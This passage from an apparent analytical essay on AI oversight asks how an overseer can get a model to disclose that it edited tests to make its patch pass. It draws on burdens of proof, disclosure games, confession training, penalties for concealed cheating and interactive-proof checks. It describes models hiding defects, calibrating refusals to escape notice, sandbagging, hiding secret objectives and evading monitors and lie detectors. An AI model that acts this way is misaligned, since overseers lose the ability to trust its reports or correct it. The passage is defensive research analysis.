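| Clear and convincing evidence | Preponderance, *s* > *α* and *s* − *o* > *β* | Met, since 0.8 > 0.5 and 0.5 > 0.3 |
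| Beyond reasonable doubt | Clear and convincing, and *o* < *γ* | Not met, since 0.3 is not below 0.2 |

The model cannot meet the highest standard by adding more evidence in its favour. Even with *s* = 1, the opposition *o* would still be 0.3, so the model has to answer the objection about the file dates. But if the overseer had never noticed the dates, *o* would be 0 and the same test log would prove the patch correct beyond reasonable doubt. Raising the standard therefore does not protect her against withheld evidence.

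The formulas use only the strongest argument on each side and do not add weights together, because the arguments may not be independent. Gordon and Walton borrow an example from Prakken in which two witnesses make the same statement but come from a group whose members are more likely to back each other up when a statement is false, so their agreement makes the statement less credible. Copies of one language model could be like these witnesses, so an overseer who gets the same answer from five copies should not count it five times. But under the same rule, five independent objections weighing 0.15 each would count no more than one. Gordon and Walton leave it to the audience to judge how such arguments affect one another.

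The scheme's main weakness is that its weights are hard to justify. If the overseer had given the file dates 0.15 instead of 0.3, the patch would have passed every standard, and she would struggle to defend either number. She could get the weights from another AI system, but it might miss the same problems as the model or accept its explanations too readily. Gordon and Walton set no values for the thresholds. They also reject reading the weights as probabilities, mainly because people argue about facts when the necessary statistics do not exist. Prakken and Sartor use numbers only as shorthand for comparative judgements, such as whether one argument is sufficiently stronger than another to defeat it.

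Statistics are easier to collect for AI systems than for court cases, because a model can be run repeatedly on test tasks. Repair tasks like those suggested earlier, if their answers are known, would show how often a passing log accompanies a faulty patch. These frequencies would be a better basis for the weights than her impressions, provided that the model behaves the same way in real work as it does on the tests.

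### Silence as evidence

Some legal systems treat silence as agreement, as the game DC does. Prakken and Sartor call this the burden of contesting. In Dutch and Italian civil procedure, the judge must accept a factual claim that the other party does not contest, even without evidence for it. Even if the overseer applied this rule only to the model, a model willing to lie would contest the claim.

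She could also treat a refusal as evidence and calculate how much it tells her. Suppose that 10% of patches have a hidden defect that the model knows about. When she asks whether it knows of any problem, it refuses to answer in 60% of the cases with a defect and in 20% of those without. Of 1,000 patches, 100 have a defect, which leads to 60 refusals, and 900 have none, which leads to 180. So 60 of the 240 refusals concern a defective patch:

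*P(defect | refusal)* = (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25

The refusal raises the probability of a defect from 10% to 25%. That is a good reason to look more closely, but the patch is still sound in three out of four such cases.

The inference works only because refusals are three times as common when there is a defect. A model that has information that the overseer tracks refusals can remove this difference. If it refuses in 20% of both kinds of case, 20 of its 200 refusals concern a defective patch, so the probability of a defect after a refusal is still 10%. It must then answer in the other 80 cases with a defect, either admitting the defect or lying.

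A model that withholds information but never lies has a harder time hiding defects. To hide them all, it must refuse to answer whenever there is a defect, and it must also refuse whenever there is none, or its refusals would be evidence of a defect. It can then never tell the overseer that a sound patch is sound. Whether it would accept this limitation depends on its rewards.

A burden of proof still works when a model's refusals to answer are uninformative. If the model must show that it knows of no problem, a refusal means it has failed to do so, and the overseer can reject the patch without believing it is faulty.

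The silence in the model's first report, which did not mention the tests, is harder to interpret. The overseer had not asked about them, and she can't tell what the omission means unless she knows how often honest reports mention such things. If the project required every report to list the test files the model changed, an empty list would be a false statement she could check.

### When ignorance is a reason

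"Nobody has shown that the patch is faulty, so it is correct" is an argument from ignorance, which textbooks traditionally list as a fallacy. Its strength depends on how thoroughly people have looked. Suppose again that 10% of patches are defective, and that a review finds 80% of defects and raises no false alarms. Of every 1,000 patches, 920 get a clean result and 20 of those are defective, so a clean result lowers the probability of a defect to about 2%. But if the model chose which files to show the reviewer, and the review therefore finds only 10% of defects, an equally truthful report that she found nothing leaves the probability at about 9%.

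An argument from ignorance can also be reasonable when somebody has to act before the evidence is complete. Macagno and Walton describe legal presumptions as practical devices that let reasoning proceed when there is not enough evidence to prove a claim. A presumption determines what to do for now, and the overseer should not treat it as a finding about the patch.

Prakken and Sartor make a similar distinction between default and inverted burdens. If a party fails to meet a default burden, its claim is merely unproved, but if it fails to meet an inverted burden, the opposite of its claim counts as established. In their example from Italian malpractice law, the doctor must prove that he was not negligent, so the court treats him as negligent if the evidence is balanced. In the patch case, the model's failure to prove *original* is enough to reject the patch, but it does not justify an incident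 report stating that the model edited the tests, unless somebody has deliberately inverted the burden on that point.

Legal rules may not apply to every conversation. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) notes a controversy about how far they extend to everyday argument, and Walton, in *Presumption, Burden of Proof and Lack of Evidence*, finds that no theory of presumption is widely accepted. But a patch review is more like a trial than a chat, because someone has to make a decision at the end.

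### The model's burden

The model should bear the burden of proof for its own claims about the patch. It made the claims, it has better access to the evidence than the overseer does, and it can usually produce a file comparison or a test run with little effort. The overseer can also ask for these things without knowing whether the model is honest.

The main argument against this is that she will reject some sound patches. Suppose the team loses 30 hours of work if she accepts a faulty patch and 2 if she rejects a sound one. If the probability of a defect is 10%, the team loses 3 hours on average if she accepts and 1.8 if she rejects, so she should reject. She should accept once the probability falls below about 6%, as it does after the thorough review. But if the fix is urgent and the team would lose 10 hours if she rejected a sound patch, the break-even point rises to 25%, and even the refusal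 in the earlier example would not justify rejecting the patch.

Lawyers have a similar dispute. The philosopher Larry Laudan argued that requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt leads to the acquittal of a large number of guilty people, and *Laudan’s Error. Reasonable Doubt and Acquittals of Guilty People* disputes his argument. Rejecting a sound patch is like acquitting a guilty person, since in both cases a true claim fails to meet a strict standard. Overseers will probably underestimate how often they reject sound patches, because they hear nothing more about them, whereas faulty patches that they accept tend to cause trouble later.

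### The developer's burden

The overseer cannot find out from one conversation whether the model tends to hide things. Its developer trained it and can test it thousands of times, so there is a strong case for placing the burden on the developer to show that the system as a whole is safe. The usual proposal is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. Clymer and colleagues' *Safety Cases* (2024) adapts the idea from other British industries and sorts the possible arguments into four kinds: the system cannot cause the harm, control measures would prevent it, the system is trustworthy, or credible AI advisers judge it safe.

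*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that it is more efficient to put the burden of proof on developers when experts cannot specify which precautions would reduce the risk enough. Under the scheme in *Affirmative safety* (2024), a regulator sets the acceptable level of risk and the developer must show that it stays below that level. If the developer could set its own standard of proof, it would have little to prove. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that AI companies' versions of the safety case blur the difference between setting a risk threshold and showing that a system meets it.

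Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, show what a developer would have to prove. Their imagined system does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The company trains it through debates between AI systems, and the developer must defend four claims:

1. Training has made the system good at the debate game.
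2. A system that plays the game well gives correct answers, apart from a small share of errors.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a limit once the system is in use.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

The sketch lists objections to its own claims and leaves some of the boxes for evidence empty. One empty box is for the claim that the main threat to training is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain successful strategies so that training will not reinforce them. It might never use a good counterargument that it wants to hide, which is another case of withholding. Buhl and colleagues call their belief that this is the main threat "mostly a hunch". They also have no reliable way yet to rule out exploration hacking, and they conclude that nobody can currently make a strong argument for alignment from the sketch. When the developer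 has the burden of proof, the empty boxes mean that the case fails, but if critics had the burden, the case would stand until one of them proved that the system was dangerous.

Even a complete safety case of this kind would not settle whether a particular patch is correct. A system that gets at most 1% of its answers wrong could still have gotten that patch wrong.

Some safety engineers doubt that AI developers are using safety cases properly. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that the AI literature relies on an argument from ignorance, presenting a system as safe because its developer cannot find problems with it before release. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that tests are only one part of the argument for their safety. The objection is weaker if the tests were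 likely to find any problem that existed, but that likelihood is hard to estimate for a model that might behave differently when it recognises a test.

The developer's safety case may also not apply to the overseer's own setting. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses a Google DeepMind safety case that claimed the model was unable to cause harm but assumed human oversight. A customer who buys a model does not get the developer's oversight with it. The same paper expects that inability arguments will probably stop working for the most capable systems, and reports no known safety case showing that a model is aligned wherever a customer might use it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that developers must bear the burden of making safety cases, but considers it fairly likely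 that much of the responsibility will keep falling on the companies that deploy the models. So for now, the overseer and her team will have to do some of this work themselves.

### The overseer's burden

If the overseer goes further and accuses the model of lying, she should have the burden of proof. The accusation is her claim, and a model that made an honest mistake has no obvious way to prove that it did not mean to deceive her. A false accusation can also do lasting damage if the developer retrains the model in response, because the training may penalize honest behaviour, such as volunteering that it had made an error, which looked like a confession to lying.

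The standard of proof should depend on what she plans to do. A scintilla of evidence is enough for another look at the files, while withdrawing the model from use might require clear and convincing evidence. Because the model has more information than she does, it will often escape the accusation if it lies carefully. She can still reject its patch whenever the model fails to support it, whether or not she can prove that the model lied.

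## Can rewards make a capable respondent disclose what it knows?

If a model's goal is to get its patch accepted, a burden of proof gives it a reason to support its claim, but no reason to disclose that it edited the tests. The other rules of a dialogue game don't give it one either, because they attach no payoffs to moves. A developer can attach payoffs when training the model, and this might make disclosure the better choice for it. How well this works depends mostly on what the developer can check.

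### A theorem about full disclosure

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested parties produce a desired result. Fan and Toni apply it to dialogues in *Mechanism Design for Argumentation-based Information-seeking and Inquiry*. They prove that in an inquiry, full disclosure is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for a party whatever the other party does.

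Their example comes from the film *Twelve Angry Men*. One juror believes that a witness with poor eyesight is not credible, and another knows that this witness has poor eyesight. They can discredit her only if both of them speak. The theorem says that both will, given this payoff for each party:

*v* = −|*U₁*| − |*U₂*|

*U₁* contains every relevant item that the party believes but that is missing from the record. *U₂* contains every item on the record that the party does not believe. Each item in either set costs one point. The best strategy is therefore the "thorough" one from the same researchers' earlier *Agent Strategies for ABA-based Information-seeking and Inquiry Dialogues*, under which a party never passes while it still has something true and relevant to say. This is close to Black and Hunter's exhaustive strategy. (Oddly, *U₂* also includes whatever the other party contributes,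 so a juror loses a point for each thing he learns. If the other party's moves are fixed, he can't avoid that loss, so it does not affect his choice.)

Suppose the record in the patch case contains the assumption that the tests are the original ones. The model has two relevant items, that editing the tests would overturn this assumption and that it edited them. The last column adds a reward of 10 points if the overseer accepts the patch. She will accept it unless the model discloses the editing.

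| The model's choice | Fan and Toni's payoff | Payoff with the reward for acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Discloses both items | 0 | 0 |
| Withholds both | −2 | 8 |
| Withholds both and adds one false statement | −3 | 7 |

The theorem applies to a respondent that already loses a point for each relevant thing it leaves unsaid. Fan and Toni call their payoffs natural, and they are natural for jurors who want a just verdict. But an overseer could not impose them on a model as penalties, because she would have to know what the model believes to count the items in *U₁*.

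Their theorem for information-seeking dialogue is also limited by its assumption that the answerer wants to convey information for the claim in question but not against it, so the answerer's dominant strategy is to state everything that supports the claim and raise no objections. If asked whether the patch is correct, such a respondent would cite only the passing tests. It would mention the editing only if the overseer asked whether the tests had been edited.

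### When silence gives the respondent away

Economists have also studied respondents who would rather hide bad news. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a disclosure game as one in which a sender with hard evidence tries to influence a receiver's beliefs by choosing how much of it to show. The sender can omit evidence but cannot fake it. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) traces the idea that receivers in such games interpret silence sceptically to separate 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

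Suppose every patch has a quality score from 1 to 5, with each score equally likely. The model knows the score and can prove it with a certificate it cannot forge. It tries to make the overseer's estimate of the score as high as possible. If it doesn't show her the certificate, her estimate is the average of the scores at which a model would stay silent.

| Scores at which the model stays silent | Her estimate after silence | Scores at which the model would now do better to disclose |
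|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | None |

Economists call this process unravelling. She learns every score without having to trust the model, detect an omission or punish anything, because silence can only mean a 1.

However, she did have to know that the model had a certificate. In 1985 Ronald Dye analysed what happens when the sender may have no evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model has no certificate, and that it cannot prove this. A silent model may then be uninformed, in which case the expected score is 3, or it may be hiding a 1 or a 2. Her estimate after silence is:

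(0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 2)) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 1.8 / 0.7 ≈ 2.57

A model with a score of 3 still discloses it, because 3 is better than 2.57. A model with a 1 or a 2 stays silent, and unravelling stops there.

This is much closer to the overseer's position, because she cannot tell what the model knows. If she thinks it has a certificate half the time when it has one 90% of the time, the patches it is silent about have an average score of about 1.83, but she still treats them as averaging 2.57. A model therefore gains from seeming less informed than it is. She can reduce this advantage by making sure the model has the evidence and she knows it does. For example, the project's own system could run the original tests on every patch and give the model a signed result. If the model then submitted a patch without the result, she could assume the worst.

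The timing of evidence can matter too. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) finds that when evidence arrives gradually and undated, a sender may delay disclosing even good evidence, and that institutions can get it sooner by requiring timestamps. When a bad situation may later improve, timestamps can also bring out bad evidence by ruling out some outcomes in which the sender discloses it very late or never. A software team can timestamp its test runs with almost no effort.

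None of this helps when the overseer has not thought of the topic, as in the original patch case. She can be sceptical of silence about the signed result only because she expects a result.

### Proving only part of what one knows

A respondent may have more evidence than the overseer has time to check. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) asked which rules lead to the fewest wrong decisions in that situation. In their model, each of five features favours one of two sides, and the right decision is for the side favoured by at least three features. The speakers know all five features and can't lie, and each raises only points in its own favour.

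Suppose the overseer should accept a patch if at least three of its five features are good, but can check only two. There are 32 possible combinations of good and bad features. If she chooses the two features herself and decides as well as she can, she gets 10 of the 32 wrong. She does no better if she lets the model choose the two features and accepts the patch whenever both are good, since she then wrongly accepts all 10 patches with exactly two good features.

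She can cut the errors to four by accepting a patch only if the model shows her two good features from among 1, 2 and 3, or shows that 4 and 5 are both good. A patch with three good features always has such a pair, so she never rejects a good patch. A patch with only two good features passes in four cases. The model's knowledge now helps her, because if it shows her features 1 and 4, she can infer that it had no acceptable pair.

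| Procedure | Fewest possible errors out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One speaker proves two points | 4 |
| Two opposed speakers prove one point each at the same time | 5 |
| Two opposed speakers prove one point each in turn | 3 |

A second speaker helps only if it replies to the first. Under the best rule that Glazer and Rubinstein found, whether a reply succeeds depends on the point it answers. If the first speaker proves that feature 1 is good, the second can rebut this only by proving that feature 2 is bad, and any other reply concedes that feature 2 is good. People seem to follow a similar logic. In a survey of 58 students about the best reply to an expert report on Tuesday's television programmes, 69% preferred a report on Wednesday's to an equally informative one on Thursday's.

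They also describe a procedure with no errors, which they exclude because it lets a speaker make claims without proving them. The first speaker names three features as good, and the second wins by proving that one of them is bad. An overseer could use this procedure with a single check if she had a second speaker that knew as much about the patch as the model and wanted the patch rejected. A second speaker that preferred the patch to be accepted would report nothing wrong.

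If there is one speaker and time for only one check, she could use a rule from Fishman and Hagerty (1990), which Glazer and Rubinstein summarise. She ranks the possible checks in advance and tells the model to show her one that the patch passes. She then takes its choice to mean that the patch fails every check ranked higher. This assumes that the model knows all the results. If it may not know some of them, it can claim ignorance, as in Dye's game. Glazer and Rubinstein also summarise a 1994 paper by Shin with a similar outcome, in which two opposed parties may lack evidence and each reports only the evidence that favours it.

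All these rules require a list of the features that matter. An overseer can apply the best of these rules correctly and still accept the patch if the five listed features don't include the state of the test files.

### Hiding and lying in argument games

Argumentation theorists have asked similar questions about graphs of arguments. Iyad Rahwan and Kate Larson (2008) studied parties who each submit arguments to a judge and want as many of their own accepted as possible. They showed that a party gains nothing by hiding arguments if its own arguments do not attack one another, directly or through a chain of other arguments. The model with the edited tests does not meet this condition, because it has both an argument for the patch and a good argument against it. In Chiaki Sakama's debate games (2012), a player can also try to win by making claims it doesn't believe.

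Playing such games well can be computationally hard. Guido Governatori and colleagues showed in 2014 that deciding which arguments to play in a turn is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed set of arguments would succeed, but no known method always finds a successful set quickly. Like the hardness result for examination dialogue, this gives an overseer little protection, because a model can leave out one fact about three test files without searching for a strategy.

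### Paying for confessions

Developers can also try to train disclosure directly. In late 2025 OpenAI published a method in which a model produces a second output, a confession, after its answer to the task (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*). The confession lists the objectives that a good answer should have met, states whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or conflicts. An AI judge rewards the confession only for honesty. A model that cheated on the task keeps the reward for cheating and can earn a further reward by admitting it.

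Honesty can be the better strategy even when the judge is easy to fool. If a false confession deceives the judge half the time, an honest one still has the higher expected reward as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. This is plausible because the judge knows where to look after an admission. For example, a judge that would never have thought of comparing the test files can easily do so once the model says that it changed them.

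In one experiment, OpenAI's researchers trained a model against a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting. The tasks set a word count for each sentence, for example alternating between 12 and 18, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. As training went on, the judge caught fewer of these failures in the answers. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but their accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

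In a follow-up analysis, Barak and colleagues tested confessions in situations unlike those in training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to name the objective it had failed and to give the misbehaviour as the reason. When it had behaved well, training changed little. Results were worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), in which the model had read that scoring above 50% would stop its deployment. In most of the failed confessions, it admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it wanted to avoid exceeding the threshold, which is what an overseer would most want to know.

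They report that confessions fail more often when the model was confused than when it misbehaved on purpose. That is encouraging, but these experiments may not have included much deliberate concealment. The tasks gave the model reasons to cheat but no obvious reason to hide the cheating in its confession. Some of the improvement could come from a model that was already willing to confess reporting more carefully.

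Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested models that did have a reason to hide something. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, wrongly in half the cases, and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. Next they gave it longer tasks with a secret objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights whatever the price, and told it to keep the objective confidential. Before the training, it always denied having a secret objective. Afterwards it nearly always admitted to one, and when it had none, it claimed to have one in at most 1% of cases. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

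The training worked much less well when the wrong answers were not the model's own. When the researchers placed wrong answers in the conversation and trained only the admissions, the model revealed no details of its secret objectives. The admissions also had to match what the model believed. For hard questions that the model confidently got wrong, training it to admit the real error did little, but training it to report its mistaken belief restored much of the effect.

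The trained model pursued its secret objectives as often as before. It also followed its developer's instructions less often when a user contradicted them, 61% of the time instead of 72%. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, this makes the result harder to interpret, because the order to keep the secret was itself an instruction from the developer. The model also got its objectives from a prompt, and a goal acquired in training might be harder to bring out.

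Training can also make confessions rarer. *AuditBench* (2026) gave models hidden behaviours and then trained them not to admit to these, which made them confess less often. Developers could also weaken disclosure unintentionally. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. The model was initially willing to admit failed attempts. The final models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Rounding differences in the computation alone could produce an equally wide spread. A penalty for drifting from the starting model after a failed attempt made disclosure more consistent, but reduced the small models' success at the puzzles.

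Admissions can also be false. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was asked about four traits that nobody had trained into it, and it confessed to each one in response to 17.5% to 20% of the questions. Two Qwen models did so for at most 2.5%. An overseer should therefore check a confession before acting on it.

### When the trainer cannot detect the omission

A penalty for detected cheating may teach a model to hide its cheating. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) analyses a model in training that can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat and conceal it, or report that a task is impossible. The table applies the paper's formulas to an impossible task, using illustrative values. The reward is 1. The effort of cheating lowers the model's net reward by 0.05, and concealment lowers it by another 0.05. The monitor detects 90% of open cheating and 20% of concealed cheating.

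| Action | No penalty | Detected cheating earns nothing | The same, plus 0.8 for an honest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat openly | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cheat and conceal it | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Report that the task is impossible | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

With the penalty alone, concealed cheating becomes the best choice. The monitor then raises far fewer alarms, so the penalty seems to have worked. Honest reporting becomes the best choice only if its reward exceeds 0.70, and the trainer cannot calculate that threshold without knowing how much concealed cheating the monitor misses. Even a large enough reward did not always work in Hochberg's simulations of a single neural network. When it was introduced at the same time as the penalty, reports often had not replaced concealed cheating by the end of training. Rewarding reports from the start nearly always prevented this.

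Larger fines may not help. In the same analysis, no fine, however large, can deter concealed cheating unless the monitor flags such cheating more often than honest work.

The same problem affects rewards for confession. Suppose the trainer cannot tell a false "nothing to report" from a true one, so both earn the same reward. If an admission earns less, a model that has misbehaved will report nothing. If it earns more, a model that has done nothing wrong can gain by editing a test and then admitting it. If the rewards are equal, they favor neither answer, and the model's choice may depend on habit or on which answer is easier to produce. The confession design relies partly on the honest answer being easier to produce.

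The trainer has more freedom in setting rewards when the model cannot cause the fault it reports. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models to judge short programs that the models had not written. A verdict of "correct" earned *b* without any check. A verdict of "buggy" earned *r* if the model also supplied an input on which the program failed. On a buggy program, a model that finds such an input with probability *p* earns *pr* on average by trying, and *b* by bluffing that the program is correct. It should therefore stay honest if *pr* is greater than *b*. One of their models started with *p* = 0.735, so equal rewards would have favoured bluffing, while *r* = 1.5*b* would have favoured honesty.

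In their experiments, which also covered logic problems and school mathematics, no run above the threshold ended in habitual bluffing. Most runs well below it did, although a run just below could recover if the model improved quickly enough at finding proof. Rewarding fault reports too heavily also did harm. At *pr*/*b* = 3, the two code models called only about half of the correct programs correct.

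A trainer can also create cases in which she knows the answer. She can plant faults in the training tasks, or record what the model does to the test files, and then reward disclosure accurately. In other cases, she has to hope that the honesty generalises. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) give some reason for optimism in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements that extended beyond the areas they had trained on and persisted under adversarial pressure.

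Automated lie detectors are a less promising way to cover the remaining cases. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that training against a detector reduces deception only under certain conditions, including a high detection rate and a strong penalty for drifting from the original model. Without them, a model may learn to evade the detector. High detection rates are also hard to maintain on new material. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on real lies by language models. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, the detectors barely beat models that had only been told to look for lies.

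Rewards might also teach a model to recognize when honesty is being graded, rather than to be honest. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gave checkpoints of an OpenAI model different beliefs about what their grader rewarded. An early checkpoint behaved much the same whatever it believed. A later one, after more reinforcement learning, broke promises only 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, but much more often when it believed that the grader rewarded only finishing the task. A trainer should therefore test disclosure on planted faults that look like ordinary work, and keep those tests out of training.

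## Can an overseer accept a claim without trusting the answers?

Even after training of this kind, the overseer can't be sure that the model she is questioning is honest. Interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, do not require honesty. A powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true, and the verifier asks questions that the prover would probably get wrong if the claim were false.

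In a standard illustration, a colour-blind verifier has two balls that look identical to him. The prover claims that one is red and the other green. The verifier puts the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and asks the prover whether he did. If the balls really differ in colour, she always answers correctly. If they don't, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right five times in a row is 1/32, or about 3%. The verifier can therefore test whether the colours differ without trusting what she says about them.

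An interactive proof is complete if an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. It is sound if any prover, honest or not, has at most a small probability of convincing the verifier of a false one. Inquiry dialogues are not sound in this sense, because they put no limit on the probability of accepting a false claim.

### A review with evidence checks

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, adapt the idea to a person who questions a language model and may make mistakes while checking its answers. Their main example is a conference schedule that a model claims has no conflicts. If the schedule lists Lee for a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, the organiser can expose the conflict by comparing those two entries, without reading the rest.

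For the patch, suppose that the project has 20 test files and the model claims that all of them match the originals. The review would work like this:

1. The overseer fixes the claim, the original files and a maximum number of rounds. If the model changes the claim or the patch, a new review begins.
2. In each round she asks a question and the model answers. Some questions are evidence checks. For these she picks one of the 20 files at random, asks the model for the current and original versions, and compares both with the project's own records. If she has picked an edited file and compares it correctly, the check fails whatever the model answers.
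3. Other questions only ask for clarification, such as why the model opened a certain file. The answers may help her decide what to ask next, but they don't count as evidence. They still use up a round.
4. She keeps a running evidence value, which starts at 1 and grows with each passed check. One failed check ends the review, and she rejects the claim.
5. She accepts the claim once the evidence value reaches 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the highest false-acceptance rate she will tolerate. For a 5% rate, the threshold is 20. If the rounds run out first, she rejects the claim.

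Rejection by default leaves the burden of proof on the model, so a rejected claim is merely unproved.

The value of a passed check depends on *ρ*, the probability that a correctly executed check exposes a false claim, and *c*, the probability that the overseer executes the check correctly. A false claim passes with probability at most *q* = 1 − *cρ*, and each pass multiplies the evidence value by 1/*q*. If at least one of the 20 files differs from the original, *ρ* is at least 1/20.

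### Why the bound holds against any respondent

Zhang and colleagues prove that a false claim reaches the threshold with probability at most *δ*, whatever strategy the model uses. Suppose the claim is false and the evidence value is *M*. The next check changes the value to *M*/*q* if it passes and to 0 if it fails. Since the check passes with probability at most *q*, the expected new value is at most *q* × *M*/*q* = *M*. The average therefore never rises above the starting value of 1. If false claims reached 20 in more than 5% of reviews, the average would be more than 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible. The overseer can stop as soon as the value reaches 20, without deciding the number of checks beforehand.

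Their second theorem concerns true claims. Let *a* be the probability that an honest model gives an adequate answer to a check. If *K* passes are enough to reach the threshold and the overseer has time for *K* rounds, she accepts a true claim with probability at least (*ac*)^*K*. Unlike the false-acceptance bound, this theorem assumes an honest model. Neither theorem requires the rounds to be independent.

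The table applies both theorems with *δ* = 5%, *c* = 95% and an honest model that always answers adequately.

| | A check exposes a false claim with probability 1/20 | A check exposes a false claim with probability 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest chance that a false claim passes one check | 1 − 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.9525 | 1 − 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525 |
| Each pass multiplies the evidence value by | 1.05 | 1.90 |
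| Passes needed to reach 20 | 62 | 5 |
| Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim | 0.95^62 ≈ 4% | 0.95^5 ≈ 77% |

For the patch with 20 test files, shown in the middle column, the guarantees allow the overseer to accept a false claim almost 5% of the time and a true one only 4% of the time, so her acceptance might be no evidence that the claim is true. The 4% is a worst case, which assumes that every mistake she makes causes a true claim to fail. If only one mistake in ten did so, a true claim would pass all 62 checks about 73% of the time.

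She would do better to compare each of the 20 files once. With the same rate of mistakes, she would miss an edited file at most 5% of the time and accept a true claim at least 36% of the time. A program that compared all 20 would be better still. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about a schedule with 100 requirements. An organiser who does 90% of checks correctly would need 332 passed random checks, whereas going through the list once without mistakes would show whether the schedule meets every requirement. Random checks are more useful when the list is too long to go through or when each check covers a large part of the claim.

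Freivalds' check tests a whole matrix product at once. Suppose a model multiplies two large tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, and claims that the product is *C*. The verifier picks a random list *t* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Bt*) with *Ct*, which takes much less arithmetic than multiplying *A* by *B*. If *C* has a wrong entry, changing the item of *t* that multiplies it from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results in that row. At most one of those two values can make the results agree in that row, so the check detects a wrong product at least half the time.

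Zhang and colleagues compare five of these checks with one direct multiplication of two 20 × 20 tables, allowing the same total effort for each method. Under their assumptions about human reliability, direct multiplication could accept a false claim up to 6.2% of the time, which misses the 5% target, while the five checks would do so at most 3.3% of the time. The five checks also meet the target for accepting true claims, which they do at least 91% of the time. But direct multiplication meets both targets too when its assumed mental load is halved.

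### Following up a suspicion

If the overseer chooses checks purely at random, she doesn't use what she learns along the way. When the model is vague about one file, she will want to look at that file next. But the false-acceptance bound is not guaranteed to hold if she chooses files this way, because the model could be vague about harmless files to keep her away from the edited one.

Zhang and colleagues mix the two kinds of question. Before each round, the overseer fixes a probability *λ* of making a random check, and otherwise she follows the dialogue. Even if the questions that follow the dialogue never reveal an error, a false claim passes with probability at most 1 − *cλρ*. A failed check of either kind ends the review.

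Mixing makes each pass weaker evidence for the claim. In the right-hand column of the table, setting *λ* to one half raises the number of passes needed from 5 to 12 and lowers the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim from 77% to 54%. For the 100-requirement schedule, making only a fifth of the checks random raises the number of passes needed from 332 to 1,663.

The bound also applies to only one review of one claim. If the model submits ten faulty patches in turn, revising each after a rejection, the chance that at least one is accepted could be as high as 40%. And *c* has to hold even when the model tries to make the checks difficult, for example by burying an accurate comparison in pages of confusing output. Measuring volunteers' average success rate would not establish that *c* holds in such cases.

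### Simulations without people

Nobody has yet tested whether people can carry out such checks reliably. Zhang and colleagues report only simulations in which a second language model plays the human's part. The simulations use a procedure from *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026). The prover gives an answer with three to five supporting claims, and the verifier accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim. The verifier runs no prescribed checks and keeps no evidence value, and Sedoc and colleagues state that the formal guarantees do not transfer to the procedure.

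The experiment tested whether answers that the verifier accepted and the prover never revised were more accurate than the rest. The models answered 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test of academic knowledge.

| Test | Prover and verifier | Accuracy of answers accepted without revision | Accuracy of the rest |
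|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.5% | 51.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15% | 22% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 31% |

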